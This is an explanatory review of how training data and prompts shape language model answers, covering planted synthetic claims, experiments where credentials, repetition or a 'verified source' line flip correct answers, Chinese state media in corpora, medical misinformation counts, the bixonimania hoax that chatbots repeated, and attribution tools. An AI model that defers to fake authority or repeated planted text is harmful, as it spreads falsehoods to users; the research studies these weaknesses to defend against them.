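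For the Halden footbridge, this suggests that a model trained on fifty newspaper-style articles saying 1931 and fifty social media posts saying 1913 would probably favor 1931, even if that year were wrong. The preference score measures how often one version wins, not by how much, so the number of extra posts needed to cancel the advantage is unknown.

### From one planted claim to a whole corpus

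Both sets of experiments started with already pretrained models, so they can show how an existing model responds to a formal article or a famous name, but not how it came to respond that way. Li, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their explanation by changing a pretraining corpus. A direct test would insert competing claims into a corpus before training from scratch, as the Hubble researchers did with their biographies, and would assign each claim's style and credentials at random.

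Finetuning on one claim also makes it far more concentrated than it would be in pretraining. The 40,000 synthetic documents contain about 20 million tokens and made up half the documents in the finetuning mixture. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, they would account for about one token in 750,000, among many pages that contradict them. Alex Cloud and Stewart Slocum warn in *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025) that training on such narrow data can make a subject unusually prominent in a model and produce knowledge that carries over less well to other tasks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that a model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text can reveal the general content of such training data.

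The order of training also matters. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) compared adding synthetic documents about invented companies and people before post-training with adding the same documents afterwards. Either way, Qwen3-14B assigned a probability of about 95% to these companies and people being real. But adding the documents afterwards also raised the probability it assigned to unrelated made-up names being real by roughly 30 percentage points, compared with 5 points when the documents came first. In a related experiment, a finetuned model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

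This side effect complicates the comparison between real and fictional institutions. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model that had already been through post-training, so the finetuning may have made the model more likely to treat fictional institutes as real. Their marker should have limited the problem, since a similar marker in tests by Nutter and colleagues reduced the average probability given to made-up names from 59% to 28%. The side effect also would not explain why documents that mentioned no institutions worked just as well.

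## How trained models weigh sources and credentials when they answer

Naming famous institutions in training documents did little to strengthen a model's belief, but including someone's title in a prompt can change the model's answer. Researchers measure the effect in prompts by giving a trained model a question and someone's answer to it, and varying only the name, title or institution attached to that answer.

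### What prompt experiments can reveal

Some of these experiments use sources that do not exist, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. If models consistently prefer this registry's claims to a social media user's, they must have learned something general about official records during training, because no web page described this one.

The experiments cannot show at which stage the models learned to prefer official sources. Many web pages treat official records as authoritative, so the preference could come from pretraining. Post-training could also teach it, for example if human raters favour answers based on official sources. Nearly all the models in this section had been through both stages.

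To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same prompts to a base model and to each later version of it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It cites a 2023 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, who reported that OpenAI's base models were not sycophantic at any size. Deference to sources could have a different origin from sycophancy, because an experiment described below found that it partly depends on different signals inside the model.

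### Equally plausible facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ran the most carefully controlled test of source preferences in *Whose Facts Win?* They started with 373 invented people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and made 7,440 pairs of descriptions that differ in one detail. For example, two tables about a woman named Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth. When neither table had a source, the models chose the altered version about half the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

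The researchers then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and asked 13 open-weight models which date was right. They measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If naming the sources raises the probability of the registry's date from 0.50 to 0.62, the preference within that pair is 12 percentage points. Many models favour a table because it comes first or because it comes second, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

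All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both private persons and social media users. The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. But the differences between named sources could be small. Gemma 3 4B preferred a table from a government agency to an unattributed one by 29.6 points, but to one from a social media user by only 3.4.

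All the models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to large numbers. Academic titles had only a weak effect, with most models slightly preferring "Prof. Evan Mason" to "Mr. Jared Baker".

The models' stated preferences between sources did not always match their behaviour. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared stated with actual preferences in 195 cases. In 139 of them the stated preference was in the same direction and stronger, but in 38 it was the reverse of the model's behaviour.

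### Repetition can reverse the ranking

A social media user could beat a government agency if the user's table appeared twice. The researchers tried three arrangements to find out why.

| What supported the social media version | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
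| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

The second user made little difference unless the table appeared again. All the models favoured the repeated version even when one user had supplied both copies, so they were responding mainly to the repetition rather than to a second source. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

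Finetuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repetition, using the loss

L = 0.2 · KL(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(U)) + 0.8 · KL(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(R)).

Here f_t is the original model, f_s is the copy being trained, U is a prompt without repetition and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary answers close to the original model's, and the second stops the repeated table from changing those answers.

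They trained the copy on newspapers and private persons, then tested it on government agencies and social media users with a prompt that asked it to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and an unattributed table, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The copy kept 72.5% of the preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3% and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

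The remedy therefore mostly preserves the model's existing preferences among sources, including undeserved ones. It also does not teach the model to tell whether a second user checked the claim or copied it. The researchers tried it on only one small model and do not know whether it would work in a real search system.

### When an expert endorses a wrong answer

Titles seem to have a much larger effect in experiments that attach them to an answer to an exam question. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular option was correct. They tested 11 models with four ranks in each field. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. When a first-year medical student endorsed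 a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points. It fell by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did so, and rose by 38.1 points when the physician endorsed the right answer.

The general gradient is more reliable than the individual figures. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write anything, and some models did little better than guessing even without an endorsement. This method also gives little evidence about whether a reasoning model would notice the error if it had time to work through the question.

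Mammen and colleagues also found a link between claimed expertise and expert style. They recorded a model's activations on correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high school student, with no titles in the text. When they subtracted the average difference between the two styles from the activations, models were less likely to follow a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer. Models may therefore represent an expert's tone and title in overlapping ways, which would help explain how a page could gain influence by sounding professional.

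Models can abandon a correct answer when the prompt merely claims that a wrong one is verified. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with the line "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, this changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without the line. In the five open-weight models, hedged suggestions changed the fewest answers and the "verified" wording changed the most.

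In most of the models, this note had more influence than a user who claimed to be a domain expert. Kumar and Chopra then removed the part of the activations that distinguished prompts with a wrong source from neutral prompts. In three open-weight models, this reduced agreement with the wrong source by about 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the corresponding signal for users reduced it by at most 11 points. A developer who trains a model to disagree with its users may therefore leave its deference to sources almost intact.

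*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects of rank in 308 clinical cases. When GPT-4o disagreed with a medical student, it switched to the student's answer in 2.0% of cases, compared with 12.8% for a specialist. The figures were 3.5% and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 3.1% and 5.8% for Qwen3.7-plus. A claimed record influenced GPT-4o more than rank did. It switched in 18.8% of cases when told in the prompt that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases, which it had not seen.

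In another test, supporting arguments influenced GPT-4o more than titles did. The model first gave its own answer and then received a physician's, sometimes with a title, a supporting argument or both. GPT-4o itself had earlier made up the plausible arguments for wrong answers.

| What came with the physician's answer | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
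| A title | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| A title and an argument | 38.7% | 97.8% |

A false page with a detailed explanation may therefore be more dangerous than one that relies on its author's credentials. But the same openness to arguments let the model correct almost all of its own errors, so making it harder to persuade would also make it worse at correcting them.

### Why titles matter more in some experiments

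The difference from *Whose Facts Win?* probably has several causes, although no study has varied them one at a time. One is relevance, since a physician's training bears directly on a medical question but a professor has no special knowledge of Sarah Kim's date of birth. A civil registry would be a better authority on the birth date than either, and the models in that paper did favour government agencies.

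The experiments also set up different comparisons. Schuster and colleagues gave both versions a source and a full table, so the title gave one version a small advantage. In the exam experiments, the expert was usually the only outside source, and the prompt named a specific answer. Naming an answer could itself account for some of the measured effect, though the gap between students and physicians shows that rank matters too. Calling an answer "verified" goes further than giving a title, because it implies that someone has already checked the answer.

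Claiming a professional title can make a model less likely to abandon a correct answer. When Zhu and colleagues repeated plain disagreement for ten turns, GPT-4o changed 22.7% of its correct answers at some point. When the person disagreeing claimed to be a senior physician, it changed 8.3%.

### When deference is reasonable

Following an expert who turns out to be wrong is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a question has five options, and a model gives its own choice, A, a probability of 60% and each of the others 10%. A physician who is right 90% of the time on such questions chooses B. If her errors fall evenly on the four wrong options and are unrelated to the model's, the odds of B against A are

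(0.1 × 0.9) : (0.6 × 0.025) = 6 : 1.

The model should switch to B, even if this is one of the physician's rare errors. If she were right only half the time, the odds of B to A would be 2:3 and the model should keep A.

An experiment that attributes only wrong answers to experts can measure the harm of deference but not the benefit. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) measured both in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* by giving four models 5,000 exam questions in five languages. When the models had first answered a question correctly, telling them "A subject expert chose option X" led them to the wrong option 41.1% of the time. Attributing the same option to most people who saw the question did so only 12.5% of the time. This is consistent with the finding in *Whose Facts Win?* that naming two users above one table had little effect.

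The models answered 49.9% of questions correctly when an irrelevant sentence replaced the endorsement. Accuracy rose to 84.9% when the expert was right and fell to 30.0% when the expert was wrong. If experts are right in a fraction r of cases, the models' overall accuracy is 84.9r + 30.0(1 − r), which exceeds 49.9% once r is above about 0.36. Genuine experts would often pass that threshold. On the web, though, an author may merely say that an expert supports a claim, and such claims could be right much less often.

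A test of excessive deference would need to compare a model's behaviour with a calculation of this kind, which requires knowing how confident the model was beforehand and how reliable the source is on similar questions. The test should include right and wrong endorsements in realistic proportions, keep the wording and the endorsed option the same for every source, and measure how often the model would have switched to that option anyway. It should also let the model say it is unsure or ask for evidence. Ravikiran and Vohra kept the wrong option fixed, but they acknowledge that some of the first answers may have been lucky guesses and that their wording differed between sources, with the student described as having "guessed" and the others as having "chose[n]".

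The researchers also told the models how often a source was right, and the results are a clearer sign of a problem. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to the source's wrong one.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

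Gemma's sharp rise may be reasonable. Qwen followed a usually wrong source as often as a usually right one, which is hard to defend at any level of confidence. GPT-5.4 also barely took the source's accuracy into account, though it seldom switched answers.

### Real websites and the models' own ratings

Early work on how models weigh web evidence paid little attention to who had published it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A passage's relevance to the question affected the models' answers much more than its style did, and adding scientific references did not make a passage more convincing. The researchers did not show the models the web addresses, so the models had no direct way to consider the publisher.

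In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) did name the publisher. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the teacher-to-pupil ratio in a given country and year, then asked again after telling the model that a real news site had reported a certain figure. The figure was either correct or off by a factor of two or three, and the researchers assigned it independently of the site. The 132 sites ranged from obscure to popular and from unreliable to reliable, according to a composite of existing ratings.

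The size of the change between the model's first and second answers had a rank correlation of 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in rank. Both correlations are tiny, but popularity consistently mattered more. The researchers suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

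Some of this insensitivity to sources may be justified. A model with high confidence that a figure is three times too high should reject it no matter who published it. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again, so the models' answers can be compared with their own ratings. Those ratings correlated at 0.41 with the composite ratings, so they carried some information about which sites were reliable. How far the models changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and 0.09 with the composite ones. The models therefore misrated some sites and also made incomplete use of their own ratings. Asking for a rating first did help, since the correlation between the size of the changes and the composite ratings was only 0.03 without it.

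In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap with whole documents. They had GPT-4o write about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each document with a matching web address. They then told other models to ignore untrustworthy documents. The table shows how often three models from 2024 and 2025 failed to do so, giving each model's range across the sources tested.

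| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only an untrustworthy document has the answer | 99–100% | 96–100% | 37–71% |
| Follow the better of two conflicting documents | 10–34% | 1–7% | 3–29% |
| Leave a worse document's information out of a summary | 20–79% | 24–79% | 5–67% |

The models did best when a more reliable document contradicted a less reliable one. When no document contradicted an unreliable source, they often used its information, even though they could identify it as unreliable when asked. In one case, Gemini classed fan fiction as non-factual in its reasoning, but its summary included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. This is better evidence of excessive trust than a model accepting a wrong answer from a physician, because Gemini did not follow its instructions or its own assessment of the source.

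Ahdritz and Kleiman attribute the problem partly to the lack of source labels in pretraining. They did not test this explanation, and the summaries suggest that difficulty following instructions over a long text also contributes.

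## Copied and false claims traced from real web text to model answers

Experiments with invented people and planted facts let researchers control what a model reads, but they don't show how much real web pages shape a chatbot's answers. To trace an answer to such pages, a researcher has to show that the pages are in a corpus, that the model trained on that corpus, and that the pages changed the answer. Work on Chinese state media, disputed medical claims and an invented eye condition has established different parts of this.

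### State media without the masthead

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party scripts some of the news that Chinese outlets publish. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this text in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They compared its 189.5 million Chinese-language documents with scripted articles and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app.

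*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, describes the method. The researchers listed every run of five words in each document and calculated

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b record how often each run occurs in the two documents. A similarity of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two 500-word articles with no internal repetition would reach that threshold if they shared a single passage of about 104 words.

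By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenary meetings, the share was 24%. The researchers point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is somewhat lopsided, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. A match can also be an article that quotes an official text at length to criticise it.

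Most of the matching documents had lost any visible link to the state. Only about 12% came from known government or news websites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. For example, a party newspaper might publish an article under its masthead, a local paper might reprint it, and a company might then paste several paragraphs into its own site without saying where they came from. The crawler stores that copy under the company's address, and the training program normally drops even the address. CulturaX has no reliable address for about 48 million of the Chinese documents.

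Counting by web address therefore misses most copies. Li and colleagues counted this way and found that state outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The two figures come from different corpora and different lists of websites, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

### Did the copied text change the answers?

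OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it by giving each model the first half of a distinctive phrase and checking whether it could supply the rest. They used 1,000 phrases from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text (*Memorization Evidence*). A completion counted if its edit distance from the real ending was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the wording could differ a good deal. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3% to 10% of the state media phrases, at least as many as from the general web text.

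Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, generally completed more. The companies' corpora therefore probably contain state media text, which fits the earlier findings on repetition and memorisation. The completions don't show which pages were involved, and some official phrases may be formulaic enough to guess.

An experiment with an open model gives better evidence that such text can change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues chose Llama-2-13b because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They continued its pretraining on scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled outlets, or general Chinese text from CulturaX. They asked the original model and the further-trained versions the same questions about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave a more favourable answer than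 the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three collections in the experiment made the answers more favourable. Scripted articles had the largest effect and general web text the smallest. Part of the 80% therefore reflects training on Chinese text of any kind. A random 6,400 documents from CulturaX would include only about 100 that match state media, so those matches probably do not explain all of the general text's effect. Censorship may also have shaped the other documents, since it influences what ordinary people publish.

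After further training on 64,000 scripted documents, the model, which had originally called China an autocracy, called it a democratic country. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* advises caution because models tend to be influenced more by recently added documents. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among billions of others.

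If commercial models had learned from the same material, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each was from, and rated the Chinese one as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the result did not differ from chance, so the Chinese answers were not simply warmer in tone. Osmonbekov (2026) gives the figures from a larger comparison in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

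| Model | Chinese answer rated more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

In *Cross-National Audit*, Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They asked models roughly 135 politically sensitive questions per country, in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers favoured its government. In the original study, a GPT model judged the GPT models' answers and a Claude model judged the Claude models' answers, so the judges may have shared blind spots with the models they judged. The researchers later used a panel of six judges for most of the newer models and found the same pattern.

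The study of 37 countries is correlational, and the countries differ in much besides language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* similarly notes that, for models from different regions, the choice of training data, the languages supported and the moderation policies are hard to separate. Post-training could also lead models to treat governments differently. Osmonbekov describes tests in which Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, gave ten commercial models identical requests for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal or lèse-majesté laws, which suggests a learned rule about legality rather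 than a favourable opinion of the king.

Waight and colleagues have shown directly that state text is in an open corpus and that further training on it changes one open model. It is reasonable to infer from the phrase test that commercial models trained on similar text. The claim that this text explains these models' more favourable answers in Chinese rests on the combined evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that no single study proves it. They have no evidence that governments wrote the articles with chatbots in mind, though they expect governments to try.

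### Filtering by address and by topic

A developer could remove state media before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for Russian text in a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Tilde first used blacklists to exclude web addresses linked to propaganda and misinformation, many of which EU countries already block. It still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, as you would expect if copies circulate on ordinary websites.

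They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They removed the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

This catches copies that an address filter misses, but a page's topic doesn't show who wrote it or whether it is accurate. The same clusters could contain exiled journalists' reports on the war, historians' work on the Soviet period and Russian speakers' accounts of being gay. A model trained on what is left would have to get most of its knowledge of these subjects from other languages. A company that considers the Russian-language web badly polluted on these subjects may find that acceptable, but it is still making a political choice about which subjects a model should learn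 in Russian.

Filtering by web address is more precise but depends on someone's list of sites. Li and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by how much control a government has over them. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. A developer who used the 2025 labels to filter a whole corpus would also delete articles from before the change, such as those from 2015.

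The loss from removing state media also varies by language. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues examined, and 58.5% of those come from state-controlled outlets, so removing those outlets' pages would cut about a tenth of an already small collection. In Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, state media account for 7.7% of pages, but all of these come from independent public broadcasters. Removing all state-funded media would discard some of the best reporting in the language.

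A filter also cannot restore articles that censorship prevented anyone from publishing. If local newspapers may not criticise a president, deleting official praise from the corpus does not add any criticism. The model may also find the deleted praise when it searches the web. Li and colleagues gave models state media articles along with questions about territorial disputes, and the answers shifted towards the claims of the country that published the articles. The shift was largest for articles in English aimed at foreign readers.

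### Disputed medical claims in open corpora

Researchers can avoid guessing about a company's data by studying models with public training corpora. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three corpora for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism. They also tested a model associated with each corpus: OLMo for Dolma, Flan T5 for C4, and Alpaca for RedPajama. The last pairing is looser because RedPajama is a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, and Alpaca was made from LLaMA.

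They began by finding every document that contained both keywords of a claim, for example "vaccines" and "autism". Many of these mentioned the two words in unrelated places, so the researchers scanned for documents in which the keywords were within 200 characters of each other and kept up to 100 of them. GPT-4o then labelled each one as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The support ratio leaves out the unclear documents:

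R = n_support / (n_support + n_against)

To estimate the number of supporting documents in the whole corpus, they scaled up from the sample:

N_support = n_support / (n_support + n_against + n_unknown) × ρ × N_total

N_total is the number of documents that contain both keywords, and ρ is the share of scanned documents in which the keywords are close together. Suppose N_total is 100,000, ρ is 40%, and a sample of 100 documents has 30 supporting, 20 opposing and 50 unclear. The support ratio is 60%, and the estimated number of supporting documents is 0.3 × 0.4 × 100,000, or 12,000.

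The table gives some of the results for Dolma. The last column follows from the other two.

| Keywords | Support ratio | Supporting documents | Implied opposing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% | 330 | 170 |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 3,200 |
| Gerson therapy and cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Antiperspirant and breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 46,000 | 100,000 |
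| Ivermectin and COVID | 30% | 27,000 | 63,000 |
| 5G and COVID | 13% | 7,000 | 47,000 |
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 330 | 7,900 |

In both OLMo and Alpaca, the tendency to endorse a claim followed its support ratio more closely than its number of supporting documents, possibly because that number leaves out opposing documents. The claims in the first and last rows each have about 330 supporting documents in Dolma, but the microchip claim also has thousands of opposing ones. Every model denied that there was any evidence for microchips in vaccines. The two claims with the highest support ratios were that magnets help arthritis and that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer, and none of the three models with public corpora denied either.

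Frequency matching would predict this. Fame may even work against a false claim, because a theory that alarms doctors attracts rebuttals, while a remedy that looks harmless may attract few.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. Jia and colleagues asked four general models, the three above and Llama 3.1, both neutral questions ("Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?") and questions that assumed the claim ("How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"). The models supported the claim in 10% of answers to the neutral questions and 31% of answers to the loaded ones, so a user who already believes a claim is more likely to have it confirmed. Models with additional medical training did not do clearly better, supporting the claim in 17% of answers to the neutral questions and 27% to the loaded ones.

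These percentages are based on only 48 answers to each kind of question (four models and 12 claims), so 10% is about five answers. One of the researchers classified the answers by hand. The support ratios are also uncertain. If half of a sample of 100 documents were unclear, a measured ratio of 60% could easily reflect a true ratio of about 46% to 74%, even if GPT-4o labelled every document correctly.

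The correlation also does not show that the documents caused the answers. The claim that vaccines contain microchips is less plausible than the claim that magnets help arthritis, and a model might use its general knowledge to reject the first without having learned from any rebuttal. Jia and colleagues have shown what the corpora contain and what the models answer, and the link between corpus and model is well documented for OLMo and Flan T5, but the influence of the counted pages on the answers is still an inference. To test it, a researcher would have to add or remove opposing pages and train the model again.

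The researchers counted documents rather than independent sources, so copying could distort the counts. They found many duplicates, especially among the unclear documents, and suggested that counting only unique documents might predict the models' behaviour better. It might not, since models also learn from repeated copies.

GPT-4o also classified the sources of the supporting documents in Dolma, using each document's web address and first 5,000 characters. Most came from commercial health websites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few from peer-reviewed research. A filter could use these classifications, but it would remove good pages along with bad ones. Patient forums, for example, supplied 56% of the relevant documents that explained the abbreviation "BM" as breast milk. The corpus also includes documents that dispute accurate claims. Of the Dolma documents that took a position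 on whether the measles vaccine is safe and effective, 17% opposed the claim, often by describing personal experiences.

### Bixonimania, a disease with four pages

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, put a new false claim on the web. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after exposure to blue light from screens. Because the team made up the name, any chatbot that described the condition correctly must have drawn, directly or indirectly, on text the team had planted or on details in the user's question.

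The name "bixonimania" first appeared in a blog post on 16 March 2024. The team published two posts and then two preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April, and the second, *Bixonimania* (2024), on 6 May.

The second preprint has nearly every sign of authority a page can display. It reports a randomised trial with p-values and ethical approval, and its listed authors call themselves doctors at a university. Its reference list includes papers with "bixonimania" in their titles, supposedly published in 2023, the year before the team introduced the name. The university and the lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, do not exist. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the aim was to look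 credible to both software and a careless human reader.

A careful reader would have found plenty of warnings. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser", and the trial's design is called "r-BS" in the title. The methods section describes the participants as "made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z on a medical scale that runs from I to VI. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The listed funder is a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, and the funding was for its "work in advanced trickery". At least one of the preprints also said that the entire paper was made up.

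Chatbots described the condition anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some questions named the condition, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

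In Osmanovic Thunström's own tests, a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies. It would suggest bixonimania, the invented condition, only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

### Training or live search?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how text travels from Common Crawl into a language model, and mainly presents the chatbots' answers as examples of that process. It is an unlikely explanation for the earliest answers, from April 2024, because a large commercial model takes months to train and the first blog post was less than seven weeks old at the time. At the end of that month, the first preprint had been online for less than a week and the second did not yet exist.

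Live search explains these answers more easily. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, and a search for a word that appears on only a handful of pages will find those pages. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the systems picked up the blog posts immediately and notes that chatbots also take in information from the internet in real time. A chatbot that found the posts this way would have been relying on contextual knowledge. Its failure would resemble the one in Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, where models used information from unreliable documents when no other document contradicted it.

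The user's question may also have supplied part of the answer. A question such as "Is bixonimania caused by blue light?" contains the name and the cause, so a model could produce a plausible reply without drawing on any web page. That would not explain a chatbot giving the name when the user had described only the symptoms.

Training is a more plausible explanation for answers from 2025, by which time developers could have included the pages in new models. Four pages would be very few to learn from, but no page contradicted them, so their support ratio was 100%. The published accounts of the project do not establish whether these answers came from training or live search either. A researcher could test this by switching search off and comparing models whose training data ended before and after March 2024. A model with a public training corpus would help, because the researcher could search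 the corpus for the name.

The pages also misled people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the invented work in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. According to Osmanovic Thunström, their paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and this made chatbots treat the condition as more credible, though the interview gives no measurements. The citation did give the claim a reference by doctors in a real journal, which it had lacked. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026.

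The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". Visitors now find a withdrawal notice instead of the trial, but a crawl snapshot from before that date could still contain the full text. After the report in *Nature*, several chatbots began answering correctly. Live search could have produced that change within days, because news stories about the hoax now appear beside the original claim. Those stories will also enter future training corpora, where they will probably outnumber the four pages that started the hoax.

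## Methods for tracing an answer back to training documents

In the studies of state media and medical claims, researchers chose some text and then looked for its effects on models. Training data attribution instead starts with a model's answer and looks for the documents that contributed to it. A document can contribute in several ways, and a method that detects one may miss the others.

Suppose a model states that the Halden footbridge opened in 1931. Exact matching could find a page about a bridge in another town that contains the words "footbridge opened in 1931". Retrieval could find a council history that supports the claim in different words. Researchers designed influence methods to find documents such as a list of the region's public works from 1931, which may not mention the bridge but may have done the most to make the model pick that year. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*,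 Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call the search for supporting documents corroborative attribution and the search for documents that shaped the model contributive attribution.

### Finding the exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system to search a model's full training data in real time. For each token in an answer, the system finds the longest run of text that starts there and also occurs in the training data. It uses a suffix array, which developers also use to find duplicates. The array lists positions in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts at each one. If the text from a token to the end of the answer is not in the training data, its alphabetical place is between two entries, and one of them shares the longest opening with it, so the system needs only one lookup per starting token.

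The system drops matches that lie inside longer ones or run past the end of a sentence. To favour long matches with unusual words, it then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It fetches up to ten documents for each remaining match and ranks them by the vocabulary they share with the user's prompt and the model's answer.

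For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the search covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. Users can open most of the web documents and see the original page's address, which helps them judge the source.

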